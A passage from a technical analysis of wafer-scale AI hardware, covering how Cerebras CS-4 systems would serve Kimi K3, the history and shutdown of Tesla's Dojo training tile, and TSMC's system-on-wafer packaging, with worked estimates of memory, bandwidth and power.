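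Each CS-4 rack holds three wafers, each in a removable module that Cerebras calls a backpack. The module has its own power conversion, liquid cooling and network connections. Operators can install the power equipment first and slide the wafers in later. K3 would need 20 racks for its 59 wafers, leaving one place empty. By an outside estimate from Xie and colleagues, each rack uses 125 to 135 kW, so the 20 racks would use about 2.5 to 2.7 MW. This excludes the energy for cooling, because the pumps and heat exchangers are no longer inside the rack.

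### How many requests fit

The 28 GB left on each full-attention wafer limits how many requests the system can handle at once. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, by the developers of an open-source program for serving language models, puts the cache at 1.125 KB per token in each full-attention layer, at 16 bits per number. Chieng assumes 8 bits, which halves it to 576 bytes. For a request of 256k tokens (262,144):

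576 bytes × 262,144 tokens ≈ 0.151 GB

28 GB / 0.151 GB ≈ 185 requests

Each layer has its own cache, so every request needs 0.151 GB on each of these 24 wafers. The whole installation can therefore hold at most 185 requests at once, the same as a single wafer. The real limit is probably somewhat lower, because programs and intermediate results also take up SRAM.

The linear-attention wafers have spare memory. Judging from SGLang's figures, each request needs a record of about 6.3 MB per layer. With two layers on a wafer, the records for 185 requests take up 2.3 GB of the 12 GB that the weights leave free.

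K3 can fit this many requests because Moonshot changed the attention mechanism in two ways. K3's attention runs in 96 parallel units called heads. Storing a separate key and value for every head would take 48 KB per token in each layer. In its full-attention layers, K3 instead stores one compressed vector per token, which all the heads share and which is about 43 times smaller.

The linear-attention layers store nothing per token. Each head keeps a matrix S of 128 by 128 numbers. In the simplest version, a token with key k and value v updates the matrix, and a later token reads from it with a query q:

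S ← S + k vᵀ

output = Sᵀ q

The matrix stays the same size, but entries with similar keys blur together. K3 uses a refined version that gradually fades old entries and corrects what the matrix already holds for a key before adding more. Some blurring remains, so roughly every fourth layer uses full attention, which can look up individual tokens. According to LMSYS (2026), this mixture makes K3's million-token context practical.

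The table shows how much the number of requests depends on their length and on compression. It assumes 28 GB of free SRAM and 8-bit caches. The last column is 2.6 MW divided by the number of requests with compression.

| Average request | Requests at once, compressed cache | Requests at once, uncompressed cache | Power per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64k tokens | 740 | 17 | 3.5 kW |
| 96.3k tokens | 505 | 11 | 5 kW |
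| 256k tokens | 185 | 4 | 14 kW |
| 1M tokens | 46 | 1 | 57 kW |

### Keeping all the wafers busy

Cerebras runs the wafers as a pipeline. The first wafer applies its layers to a token and sends the results, called activations, to the second, and so on until the last wafer produces the next token. That token then goes to the first wafer. The wafers cannot start a request's next token until they have finished the previous one, so a single request would leave 58 of the 59 wafers idle at any moment.

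Filling the pipeline with other requests solves this problem. While the third wafer works on one user's token, the second works on another user's, and the first on yet another's. Each stage can also process a micro-batch, a small group of requests that move through the pipeline together. The number of requests in progress is then roughly the number of stages times the size of the micro-batch. With one stage per wafer and three requests per micro-batch, K3 would have 177 requests in progress, close to the limit of 185. Chieng says Cerebras actually uses many more stages, each covering a smaller piece of the model. Larger micro-batches raise the total output but make each answer slower.

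A long pipeline needs many requests to stay full, but every request takes up SRAM. At a million tokens each, only 46 requests fit, so at least 13 of the 59 wafers would always be idle. Xie and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of the wafer, whose strength is speed with few simultaneous requests.

The links between wafers add a fixed delay to each token. On the CS-4, a direct link takes about 2 microseconds and a connection through network switches takes 3, compared with 5 for connections on the CS-3. A token that passes through all 59 wafers and returns to the start makes 59 hops, so the direct links add about 118 microseconds. At 1,000 tokens per second, the system has 1,000 microseconds for each token, and the links take about 12% of that time. With the CS-3's connections, they would take about 30%.

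Bandwidth matters much less here than delay. An ordinary model with K3's dimensions would send one vector of 7,168 numbers from wafer to wafer, or about 14 KB per token. K3 also sends summaries of its earlier layers, for a total of up to nine vectors. Even so, sending one token's data would take only about 0.4 microseconds at the Turbo's full 300 GB per second.

### Why each layer stays on one wafer

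GPU operators often split every layer across several chips, which is called tensor parallelism. Each chip multiplies the same activations by its own part of the weight matrix, and the chips then exchange and add up their partial results before the next step. This speeds up a single request because all the chips work on it at once. But it typically takes two exchanges per layer, or 186 for K3's 93 layers. At 2 microseconds each, they add at least 372 microseconds per token, about three times the delay of the pipeline. The exchanges also carry much more data than the pipeline's transfers, and the bandwidth out of each wafer is so limited that reading a long prompt would be slow.

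Splitting a layer's experts across wafers is no easier. K3 has 896 experts in nearly every layer and selects 16 of them for each token, so the system would have to send every token to several wafers and wait for the slowest. Popular experts would delay the others. Xie and colleagues conclude that pipelining is the only practical choice. For Kimi K2.6, Cerebras keeps the traffic to and from experts on the wafer's own wiring.

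This limits the size of a layer. At 4 bits per weight, 44 GB can hold 88 billion weights, and fewer if the layer also needs a cache. Cerebras advertises more than 1,000 tokens per second on models of over 10 trillion parameters. At 10 trillion parameters, the weights would take up 5 TB. If the model had 93 layers, as K3 does, each would take up about 54 GB and would not fit on a wafer. The developer would need at least 114 layers, or Cerebras would have to split some layers across wafers.

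At K3's ratio of wafers to weights, a 10-trillion-parameter model would need about 200 wafers, whose links would add 400 microseconds of delay per token. At 1,000 tokens per second, that would leave 600 microseconds per token for the calculations. The claim is therefore plausible for models with suitably small layers.

### The dispute over long contexts

Xie and colleagues made a similar calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters. They estimate that Cerebras would need at least 20 single-wafer systems to run it with a million-token context, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. They put the cost of the larger installation at more than $20 million and its power at 1 MW. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 800 GB, which nearly fills 19 wafers, so most of the other 21 would hold caches. The power estimate seems to assume the older CS-3, since 40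 Turbos would use about 1.7 MW.

The critics and the company nearly agree on how much hardware is needed. Xie and colleagues arrive at 25 wafers per trillion weights and Chieng at 20. The dispute is over whether that many wafers can serve enough requests to be worth using.

Xie and colleagues think Cerebras underestimated how long requests would become. In May 2026, they reported that the company planned for an average of 64,000 tokens and accepted no more than 128,000 on its public service. Almost half of the 432,000 requests in their sample exceeded that limit. They suspect Cerebras's average was low because its customers could not send longer requests. Their sample is biased toward long requests, as it comes from coding agents, which use far more text than most chatbot conversations. Chieng's assumption of 256,000 tokens addresses much of this criticism.

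In August, Xie and colleagues still expected OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to 256k tokens of context on Cerebras because longer caches would cost too much, although the model can handle a million. They had earlier calculated that 24 CS-3s cost as much as five of Nvidia's GB300 racks, which would have about 100 TB of HBM, compared with 1 TB of SRAM on the 24 wafers.

Cerebras replies that the number of simultaneous requests is the wrong measure, and would rather compare systems by total tokens per second per megawatt, at the same speed for each user (Owen, 2026, *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips*). This makes sense because a faster system can free the memory each request uses sooner. A 5,000-token answer takes 5 seconds at 1,000 tokens per second and 50 seconds at 100, so the wafers can produce as many tokens per second with 185 simultaneous requests as the slower system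 does with 1,850.

But the result depends heavily on the speed chosen for the comparison. Cerebras wins automatically at speeds a GPU can't reach, while at ordinary chatbot speeds the GPU can serve far more users. The argument is also weaker for agents that stop to run a program or search the web. During the pause, a request's cache either stays in SRAM and takes up space there or has to be moved out, and each CS-3 has a memory server with 6 TB of ordinary DRAM to hold it. For K3, bringing back the cache of a 256k-token request would take only about half a millisecond on the Turbo, because all 24 wafers can load their shares at once. Xie and colleagues calculated several milliseconds for other recent models on the CS-3, which is long enough to make the pipeline harder to keep full.

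Compressing the caches is the better answer to the criticism. Without compression, the 59 wafers could serve only four requests of 256k tokens at a time, and nearly all the wafers would be idle. Compression raises the number to 185, enough to fill the pipeline three times over. GPUs benefit from the same compression and still have far more capacity, but they have no 59-stage pipeline to fill. Even Xie and colleagues accept that Cerebras might be attractive for models of more than a trillion parameters, given compressed caches and enough simultaneous requests.

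Cerebras has announced arrangements with AMD (AMD, 2026) and Nvidia (GeekRadar, *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines*, 2026) in which GPUs process the prompt. This does not solve the memory problem, because if the wafers handle all of decode, they still have to hold the cache until the answer is finished.

### Training with the weights outside the wafer

During training, Cerebras keeps the model's weights in an external memory called MemoryX, so the whole model does not have to fit on the wafers. MemoryX sends the weights one layer at a time, and the wafer applies them to a large batch of tokens before the next layer's weights replace them. After the last layer, the system goes through the layers in reverse to calculate how each weight should change. The wafer sends these changes to MemoryX, which updates the weights.

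The slower the weights arrive, the larger the batch must be to keep the wafer busy. A CS-3 can receive 150 GB per second, or 75 billion weights at two bytes each. On the way forward through the layers, the wafer performs two operations per weight for every token. To use its full dense rate of about 15.6 petaflop/s, it needs a batch of roughly:

15.6 × 10^15 / (2 × 75 × 10^9) ≈ 104,000 tokens

Developers often train large models on batches of millions of tokens, which could be split among a few dozen wafers and keep them all busy. This would be harder with 2,048 systems, which Cerebras gives as the largest possible cluster. If each system needed 104,000 tokens, the batch would exceed 200 million. Real programs run below the peak rate and so need fewer tokens, but the batch would probably still have to be larger than those developers often use.

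Memory capacity is not the obstacle, since the largest version of the external memory holds 1.2 petabytes, which Cerebras says is enough to train models of up to 24 trillion parameters. That allows 50 bytes per parameter, leaving plenty of room for the extra numbers that training algorithms store with each one.

There is little public evidence of how well this works at large scale. In December 2024, Cerebras (2024) announced that it and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, had trained a trillion-parameter model on a single CS-3. According to the announcement, researchers were able to "initiate" training, which is much less than completing it. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 training tokens per weight, and training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Full training would therefore take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or about 240 years at the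 CS-3's peak dense rate. The demonstration showed that one system can handle the model's size, but a useful training run would need hundreds or thousands of such systems.

### OpenAI's purchase

Cerebras's largest contract is for running trained models. According to Xie and colleagues, OpenAI agreed in December 2025 to buy 750 MW of computing capacity, which Cerebras is to deliver in stages from 2026 to 2028. Each stage has a term of three to four years, extendable to five. OpenAI also has an option to buy another 1.25 GW, for a total of 2 GW.

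If all 750 MW went to CS-4 racks at 130 kW each, it would power about 5,800 racks with about 17,000 wafers. That would be enough for nearly 290 copies of a model like K3, which together could serve about 53,000 requests of 256k tokens at once. All these numbers would be lower if the 750 MW includes cooling, but the copies could serve considerably more requests at once if the requests were shorter.

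OpenAI's first model on this hardware, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, was much smaller. Released in February 2026, it has about 120 billion parameters, and its weights would fit on two wafers at 4 bits per weight. In May, Xie and colleagues thought that Cerebras could economically serve only relatively small models. By August, they described GPT-5.6 Sol as a frontier model already running on Cerebras wafers.

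At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion of contracted revenue still to come, essentially all of it from OpenAI. Under their contract, OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest, and it waives the interest on any part that Cerebras repays in computing capacity. OpenAI also received the right to buy about 33 million Cerebras shares for almost nothing. It gains this right mostly as Cerebras delivers the capacity, and could end up owning as much as 12% of the company. If the contract ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the rest of the loan immediately.

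## Tesla's Dojo training tile

Tesla designed Dojo to train the neural networks that drive its cars, using video from those cars. It had TSMC cut the wafer into chips, test them and join 25 good ones on a wafer-sized carrier, rather than keep the wafer whole. Tesla calls the result a training tile. The tile has about a third as much processor silicon as a Cerebras wafer but can send out data more than a hundred times as fast. Tesla unveiled it in 2021 and announced the start of production in 2023. The company ended the project in August 2025, then revived the Dojo name in January 2026 for different hardware.

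### The D1 chip

The tile's processor is the D1, which TSMC made on its 7 nm process, the same generation used for Cerebras's WSE-2. Tesla's engineers described it at Hot Chips 2022. Talpes, Williams and Das Sarma report in *The Microarchitecture of Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer* that it measures 645 square millimetres and has 354 cores and 440 MB of SRAM, or 1.25 MB per core.

Each core can multiply two small matrices, one of 8 by 4 numbers and one of 4 by 8, in a single clock cycle. That takes 256 multiplications and 256 additions. At 2 GHz, the whole chip performs:

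354 × 512 × 2 × 10^9 ≈ 362 × 10^12 operations per second

This matches the 362 teraflop/s that Tesla advertises for 16-bit arithmetic and that *The Microarchitecture of DOJO, Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer* (Talpes, Sarma and colleagues, 2023) repeats. The advertised figure is therefore a dense rate and doesn't need the correction that Cerebras's 125 petaflop/s does. The D1 performs about 0.56 teraflop/s per square millimetre, compared with 0.16 for the WSE-2. A D1 core takes up about 1.8 square millimetres, more than 30 times the area of a Cerebras core, so it has room for larger blocks of multipliers.

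At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 52% of D1 chips would have no defects. Tesla can also use some of the others because its software avoids dead cores, but all the routers that pass data between cores have to work. The chip probably has a few spare cores too, since 354 cores don't fill a grid of any sensible shape. A grid of 20 by 18 would have 360, and Tesla's figures for bandwidth across the chip are consistent with 20 rows.

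SemiAnalysis' *Tesla Dojo* puts the power consumption of the 25 chips at 10 kW, or 400 W each. The complete tile uses up to 15 kW because the power converters, external connections and carrier wiring also use a good deal of power.

### Putting the chips back on a wafer

TSMC joined the D1s using a process called integrated fan-out system-on-wafer (InFO_SoW). In fan-out packaging, the manufacturer builds thin layers of copper wiring over a die and the area around it, so the connections can extend beyond the die's edges. InFO_SoW extends those layers across an entire wafer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's wafer-sized Dojo processor is in production*, TSMC places the tested chips on a carrier wafer in a 5 by 5 array, fills the blank spots to keep the surface uniform, and connects the chips through the wiring.

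Tesla had few alternatives to a wafer-sized package. In 2021, TSMC's CoWoS package could hold about three reticle areas of silicon and its ordinary fan-out package about two, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive*. A D1 chip covers three quarters of a reticle area, so even CoWoS would have held no more than three or four D1s. SemiAnalysis calls the wafer-sized package "ludicrously expensive" but also the only way to get so much data in and out of each chip.

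The carrier replaces both the usual package base and the circuit board. 3D InCites (2020) summarises the tests that TSMC published before Tesla announced the tile. A 28 GHz signal lost 0.4 decibels less over 20 mm of wiring than in a conventional multi-chip package, which saved about 10% of the power. TSMC also simulated the stress on the most fragile insulating layers in the chips and found it 60% lower, probably because the thick, flexible wiring layers absorb some of the strain. The main drawback was heat, which the design concentrates in a small volume, so TSMC considered liquid cooling essential.

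*Super-Compute System Scaling for ML Training*, by Chang, Kurian and colleagues, explains that Tesla added 40 smaller I/O dies to the 25 D1s. The D1s send signals over very short distances at low power, and the I/O dies send them far enough to leave the tile. Cerebras cannot mix dies in this way.

*More on: Tesla's AI supercomputer* describes 50 voltage converters soldered to the back of the tile's carrier, two for each D1 chip. Another converter in the tile feeds them from a 52-volt supply. Liquid cooling removes heat from the opposite side, where the chips are. When the tile draws 15 kW, each of the 50 converters handles about 300 watts, the same as each of the 84 behind a Cerebras wafer. Because power and cooling don't come in through the edges, Tesla could use all four for data connectors.

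The tile is about 200 mm across and plugs directly into its neighbours. Six tiles form a tray, and 120 tiles form what Tesla calls an ExaPOD, which has 3,000 D1 chips and a combined rate of just over 1 exaflop/s (1,000 petaflop/s).

### Fast links at every seam

The D1 has 576 SerDes channels, 144 on each side. Unlike SerDes in the middle of a Cerebras wafer, those on the tile's central chip are all useful, because they are its only connection to the neighbouring chips. Tesla therefore needed fast links between all adjacent chips, and the chips at the tile's edge could use the same kind of link to connect to the outside.

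Bandwidth still falls with distance, as these figures from Tesla's two talks show:

| Connection | Bandwidth |
|---|---|
| Across the middle of one D1 | 5 TB/s |
| From one side of a D1 to the next D1 | 2 TB/s |
| From one side of a D1 to the next tile | 0.9 TB/s |
| From one interface card to an Ethernet switch | 0.03–0.05 TB/s |

Moving data between chips also adds delay. Data takes one clock cycle, or 0.5 nanoseconds, to move between neighbouring cores on a D1 chip, but 100 nanoseconds, 200 times as long, to move from one D1 to the next. Cerebras avoids most of this delay by running ordinary wires across the boundaries between dies on its wafer.

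With five D1s along each of the tile's four edges, the total bandwidth off the tile is:

5 × 4 × 0.9 TB/s = 18 TB/s

Tesla advertises 36 TB/s of off-wafer bandwidth for the tile, a figure that probably counts both directions. Even 18 TB/s is 120 times the off-wafer bandwidth of the WSE-3 and 60 times that of the WSE-3 Turbo. At that rate, the tile could send out everything in its SRAM in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the WSE-3.

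Assembling the tile from separate chips also gave Tesla a way to deal with failures after assembly. Each D1 chip has a programmable routing table, so it can send data around a failed neighbour. One bad joint therefore need not make the whole tile unusable, although each failed chip removes a twenty-fifth of the tile's computing capacity.

### Memory on separate cards

The tile's great weakness was memory. Its 25 chips have 11 GB of SRAM between them, while the WSE-2 has 40 GB. Most of the difference comes from the amount of silicon, which is 16,125 square millimetres on the tile and 46,225 on the wafer. The D1 also has no interface for outside memory, and InFO_SoW in the form that Tesla used joined only logic chips. (TSMC has since developed versions that put HBM on the carrier.)

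Tesla put the HBM on separate interface cards along the edges of the tiles. Each card has 32 GB, readable at 800 GB per second, and a link to an ordinary host computer. Five cards fit along one edge. In the tray that Chang and colleagues show, each of the two rows of three tiles has five cards at each end, for a total of 20 cards and 640 GB. The middle tile in each row has no cards and has to get its data through its neighbours.

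An ExaPOD has 13 TB of HBM, which implies about 400 cards with a combined bandwidth of 320 TB per second. To run at full speed, its processors would have to perform about 3,400 operations for every byte read from HBM, compared with about 300 on an H100. Tesla's software therefore had to keep nearly all the work in SRAM.

Chang and colleagues explain how this was meant to work with an example of four tiles. At the start of a training run, the software divides a single copy of the model's weights among the tiles. Just before a layer runs, the tiles exchange their parts of its weights so that each has the complete layer. Each tile then processes a quarter of the batch while the next layer's weights arrive. If that next layer is better divided by its channels (the separate features it calculates), each pair of tiles shares one copy of the weights, computes partial results and adds them. The tiles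 discard the extra copies immediately after use, so the system needs room for only about one layer at a time beyond the original weights.

This method uses bandwidth to make up for missing capacity. Cerebras also streams weights during training, but over a much slower connection, so it needs huge batches. A tile with five cards could receive about 4 TB, or 2 trillion two-byte weights, per second. By the same calculation as for the CS-3, it would need a batch of only:

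9.05 × 10^15 / (2 × 2 × 10^12) ≈ 2,300 tokens

The CS-3 needs about 104,000. Tesla's networks mostly processed images, where each position is the equivalent of a token and a single image has thousands of positions. The tile's small memory was less of a handicap for this kind of training than it would be for serving a large language model.

Getting data to the tiles was harder in practice. xpu.pub's *Tesla Dojo Loses Mojo* reports that an early version of Dojo had no interface cards and used only 4% of its arithmetic capacity because the D1s were waiting for data. Byrne also writes in *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* that Tesla at first couldn't move data fast enough and developed the cards partly in response. If so, Tesla discovered the problem before the 2021 unveiling, because the cards appear in TweakTown's transcript of the event.

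Preparing video for training was another bottleneck, because a host computer has to decode the video, straighten the images and prepare the correct answers. Chang and colleagues show that one host could prepare data fast enough for two models, but a third needed several times that capacity. Tesla responded with another custom network card, which let many more computers send prepared data to the tiles over Ethernet.

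### What the software had to do

To keep the hardware simple, Tesla left software many jobs that a conventional processor does itself, some of which Talpes and colleagues list. The cores have no virtual memory, which lets programs ignore where data is physically stored on a conventional processor. The network can deliver packets out of order, so a program has to count the arrivals before it uses the data. When a group of cores has to wait for one another, the compiler decides in advance which cores belong to the group and how signals travel between them.

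The software also had to account for the machine's layout. A packet that travels a long way occupies every link on its route, so Tesla wanted programs to keep most communication local and send little more than synchronisation signals and combined results across the whole machine. For long routes, Tesla added a shortcut through the interface cards and an Ethernet switch, which in one example cut a route from about 30 steps to 4. The shortcut required Tesla's own network protocol.

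Cerebras faces similar problems placing data on a large mesh, but it can spread the cost of solving them over many customers. Tesla was writing a compiler, a protocol and low-level code for an instruction set that nobody else used, while its Nvidia clusters ran on existing software.

### What Tesla promised and what it built

Tesla showed a working tile in its laboratory in 2021 but had no complete system. Production began in July 2023, a year behind the original public target, according to xpu.pub. That month, Musk said Tesla would spend $1 billion on Dojo but might not need it if Nvidia could supply enough chips (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk says Tesla will spend $1 billion to build a 'Dojo'*). Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that Dojo could add up to $500 billion to Tesla's market value, according to eWeek's *Tesla Ends Dojo Supercomputer, Focuses on Next-Gen AI Chips*.

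Byrne gives Tesla's targets as 13 exaflop/s by the end of 2023 and 100 exaflop/s by the end of 2024. The larger target would take about 276,000 D1s on 11,000 tiles, with a total power of 166 MW before cooling. Byrne equates it to more than 25,000 H100s, apparently using Nvidia's sparse 8-bit rate. At dense 16-bit rates, the equivalent is about 100,000 H100s.

xpu.pub describes the deployments of the first version of Tesla's Dojo as small. The project's leader, Ganesh Venkataramanan, had left the company by early December 2023 (Ludlow and Gurman, 2023, *Tesla's push into supercomputers, potentially worth $500 billion in added market value*). In January 2024, Musk called Dojo a "long shot" and said that Tesla would keep buying Nvidia GPUs.

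The Tesla tile that TSMC was producing in April 2024 was almost certainly the original, although several outlets reported that month that TSMC had begun producing a next-generation tile. UCLA CHIPS's *Expect a Wave of Wafer-Scale Computers*, for example, reproduces an article with that wording. Clarke, in *Tesla's Dojo 'training tile' in production at TSMC*, describes a 5 by 5 array of D1s and quotes TSMC as calling it the first system-on-wafer in production "for next-generation data centers". The outlets seem to have applied "next-generation" to the tile instead of the data centres. In its own announcement, TSMC (2024) said only that a logic-only system-on-wafer was already in production, and did not name Tesla.

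The actual second generation, Dojo 2, entered production around July 2025, according to xpu.pub. Little is publicly known about its design, including whether it kept the wafer-sized carrier. That month, Musk said that "Dojo 2 is good, but Dojo 3 will be great." According to Red Hot Cyber, the project ended fewer than 20 days after a promise of computing power equal to 100,000 H100s, roughly what Tesla had planned for the end of 2024.

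### The shutdown

The Decoder's *Tesla has shut down its Dojo supercomputer project* summarises an August 2025 Bloomberg report that Tesla had disbanded the Dojo team on Musk's orders. Peter Bannon, who led the project, was leaving, and the remaining staff were moving to other data centre work. About 20 people had already left, many of them for DensityAI, a chip startup that Venkataramanan had founded with two other former Tesla engineers, Bill Chang and Ben Floering. Chang had presented Dojo's system design at Hot Chips, and Floering had co-written the 2023 article on the D1.

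Musk gave a different reason in posts reproduced by Grabien, writing that it made no sense for Tesla to divide its resources between "two quite different AI chip designs". The two designs were Dojo and the series that includes AI5 and AI6, chips for running trained models in cars and robots. He considered the chips in that series "at least pretty good for training". He later added that once "all paths converged to AI6", Dojo 2 was an "evolutionary dead end". He suggested that many AI6 chips on one board could be considered Dojo 3.

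### Dojo3 is no longer wafer-scale

In January 2026, Musk announced that Tesla was restarting work on Dojo3. Early descriptions of the project conflicted. Tom's Hardware reported that it would use AI5, AI6 or AI7 chips, which fits a design with many small processors on a board. Musk called AI7 and Dojo3 "space-based AI compute" in a post quoted in TechSpot's *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown, pivots to "space-based AI compute"*. Later in the year, Tom's Hardware took the revival to mean that Tesla was still pursuing a system-on-wafer.

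Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* reports that D3, the new training processor in Tesla's November 2026 roadmap, will drop the SRAM-centred architecture and combine several chiplets with stacked HBM. ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026) says that Tesla plans to place some of these dies side by side and stack others, and calls this a major departure from the system-on-wafer design. Based on this roadmap, D3 will be a separate training chip in a package broadly like those of today's GPUs, rather than a wafer-scale processor or a board of AI5 or AI6 chips.

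*Intel wins Tesla Dojo 3 packaging contract in dual-supplier strategy*, a report reposted on a forum, says that Samsung will make the D3 and Intel will package it with EMIB, which joins neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges. The report is consistent with the account above, but it is weaker evidence than the roadmap. Tesla has not given the D3's speed, memory capacity or release date.

Tesla still plans to train on chips from its other series. EconoTimes reported on 3 December 2026, in *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw*, that the first AI5s would go into robots and training clusters. Tesla now calls these chips SI5 and SI6, for "super intelligence".

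### Why the original Dojo ended

Musk's explanation makes commercial sense. Dojo's chips were used only for training in Tesla's own data centres, while Tesla could spread the cost of AI6 over cars, robots and servers. It had signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung for AI6 weeks before the shutdown, and it could buy training hardware from Nvidia and AMD. Musk said in 2023 that a shortage of Nvidia chips was much of the reason for Dojo. But the D3 is again a separate training design, so Tesla evidently doesn't object in principle to having two designs.

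Electrek's *Elon Musk confirms he killed Tesla Dojo, but his reason raises eyebrows* (2025) argues that staff departures were the real cause and that Musk invented a better story afterwards. The timing supports this, and losing so many specialists would have made Dojo hard to continue. However, Electrek could not tell whether Bannon resigned or was dismissed, and people may have left because they could see that support for Dojo was fading. Musk had been calling it a long shot for more than a year and a half. Electrek also doubts that using the same chips for training and inference is the best solution, although it accepts that this is possible. Nvidia already sells the same GPUs for both.

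Technical problems probably ended Dojo indirectly, by making it late. Each delay gave Nvidia time to improve its chips and increase supply, which weakened the case for a custom machine. SemiAnalysis describes problems ranging from the silicon design to power delivery, and xpu.pub reports that a prototype once tripped a circuit breaker for the city. In xpu.pub's view, Tesla also aimed too broadly, and could have beaten GPUs on cost and energy with a simpler machine for driver assistance alone.

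Tesla's later changes to the design are the best evidence that it was part of the problem. The D3 has the HBM that the D1 lacked, and Tesla has stopped relying on SRAM and dropped the wafer-sized carrier. TSMC was producing the carrier by April 2024, and none of the accounts of the shutdown cite it as a cause, so Tesla's decision to drop it doesn't mean that it failed. Tesla may need it less now because packages, which could hold three or four D1s in 2021, have grown much larger.

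## TSMC's system-on-wafer packaging

TSMC made Tesla's Dojo tile with an early version of a packaging method that it now offers to any customer in two forms, SoW-P and SoW-X. SoW-P follows the approach used for Dojo. SoW-X, which is still in development, will also carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the Dojo tile lacked. TSMC has moved the expected date for SoW-X from 2027 to 2029, and by then its ordinary packages may be large enough for most customers.

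### Dies first or wiring first

Gianfagna (2025) explains in *TSMC Brings Packaging Center Stage with Silicon* that the two processes differ in the order of assembly. In SoW-P, as it did for the Dojo tile, TSMC first places tested dies on a carrier wafer, then builds the copper wiring over them and finally attaches the power modules and connectors.

TSMC makes the wiring after the dies are in place, so a serious fault in the wiring can waste all of them. Memory has been another limitation. TSMC (2021) listed memory among the kinds of die the process could combine, but the Dojo tile, the only known product of the process, had none on the carrier.

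For SoW-X, TSMC first builds an interposer, the wiring layer that the dies will sit on, across an entire wafer. Wang (2025), in *Too Important to Ignore*, describes the interposer as a mixture of copper layers and silicon bridges. A bridge is a small piece of silicon with very fine wiring, and TSMC embeds one wherever two dies need a fast connection. The copper layers provide the rest of the wiring, which is coarser. TSMC already makes its largest CoWoS packages this way, so it doesn't have to produce one flawless sheet of silicon the size of the package.

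TSMC can test the finished wiring and discard a bad interposer before attaching any valuable parts. It then bonds the processors and HBM stacks to the interposer through solder bumps, which in ordinary CoWoS are 30 to 60 micrometres apart. A resin called underfill flows between the bumps and hardens to support them. TSMC leaves the SoW-X wafer whole, whereas for ordinary CoWoS it would next cut the wafer into separate packages and mount each on a substrate, the small board under an ordinary processor.

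### A wafer with terabytes of memory

TSMC presented SoW-X in 2025 at ECTC, the main conference on chip packaging. Wang describes a design with up to 16 processor dies at the reticle limit and 80 stacks of HBM4, the successor to the HBM3 memory in Nvidia's H100. Wccftech's *TSMC Cutting-Edge SoW-X Packaging Set for Mass Production by 2027* gives 60 stacks, which may refer to a different example. Both configurations fit within the total size of 40 reticle areas, or about 34,000 square millimetres.

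The 16 processors take up 40% of that area, or 13,700 square millimetres. SoW-X would have less processor silicon than the Dojo tile and less than a third as much as Cerebras's wafer, unless the customer stacks processor dies. Most of the remaining area goes to memory, dies for outside connections and the spaces between parts.

With 36 GB per stack, 80 stacks hold 2.9 TB, or 65 times as much as the SRAM on a WSE-3. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 TB, so they would fit on one SoW-X with about 1.4 TB left over for caches. But HBM is much slower than SRAM. HBM4 has a 2,048-bit interface, and at 10 gigabits per second on each connection, the total comes to:

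2,048 × 10 × 10^9 / 8 ≈ 2.56 TB/s per stack

2.56 TB/s × 80 ≈ 205 TB/s

That is about a hundredth of the WSE-3's 21 petabytes per second. SoW-X is therefore more like a group of GPUs moved closer together than a Cerebras wafer. The H100 has five HBM stacks for its one large die, the same ratio as SoW-X, so SoW-X is roughly equivalent to 16 newer H100s on a shared carrier.

### Power and efficiency

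PC Gamer's *TSMC's next generation of system-on-wafer packaging will make today's CPUs and GPUs*, which draws on the Japanese site PC Watch, puts the power of SoW-X at up to 17,000 watts. That is about 1,060 watts for each processor and its five memory stacks, compared with 700 watts for an H100.

PC Gamer also reports that SoW-X has 65% better performance per watt than a cluster of processors that communicate over PCIe, the standard connection inside ordinary computers. Wang gives a gain of 76% over CoWoS-L, TSMC's type of CoWoS with silicon bridges. Both figures are projections, since TSMC has not yet put SoW-X into production. They are also far below TSMC's 2024 promise, quoted in TechRadar's *The socket is the motherboard part 2*, that system-on-wafer would improve performance per watt "by orders of magnitude".

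PCIe is a weak baseline because the largest AI systems connect their processors with faster links such as Nvidia's NVLink. *MoEntwine* states that links on a wafer use as little as 0.1 picojoules per bit, compared with 1.3 for NVLink, and provide up to 8 TB per second of bandwidth. According to He et al., on-wafer links have up to 10 times the bandwidth per unit of area of links that cross a circuit board and use nearly 100 times less energy per bit.

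Even so, cheaper links can't account for most of the projected gain. If each of the 16 processors sent 8 TB per second, the links would use:

16 × 64 × 10^12 bits/s × 0.1 × 10^-12 J/bit ≈ 0.1 kW

At NVLink's energy per bit, they would use 1.3 kW. The saving is 1.2 kW. But TSMC's 65% difference in performance per watt means that the PCIe cluster would need 17 × 1.65 = 28 kW to match the work of a 17 kW wafer, or 11 kW more. The rest of the gain would have to come mainly from processors spending less time waiting for data. It would therefore depend heavily on the program, and a cluster with good links would already have some of it.

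### What the factor of 40 refers to

TSMC (2025) announced that SoW-X has 40 times the computing power of "the current CoWoS solution". It had made a similar claim a year earlier, comparing it with "today's systems", according to the article that UCLA CHIPS reproduces. Gianfagna instead says the design covers 40 reticle areas, and TSMC (2026) uses the number only in that sense. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC mulls massive 1000W-class multi-chiplet processors* applies the factor of 40 to a CoWoS package of 9.5 reticle areas, which seems to be a mistake.

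At 40 reticle areas, SoW-X is about 11 times as large as TSMC's largest CoWoS package in production in 2024, which measured 3.5 reticle areas according to the company's annual report for that year. It has 16 processor dies, eight times as many as Blackwell's two. To have 40 times the computing power, each of the 16 positions would have to be five times as fast as a Blackwell die. Stacking two dies in each position could provide a factor of about two, and newer transistors and circuit designs would have to provide the other 2.5.

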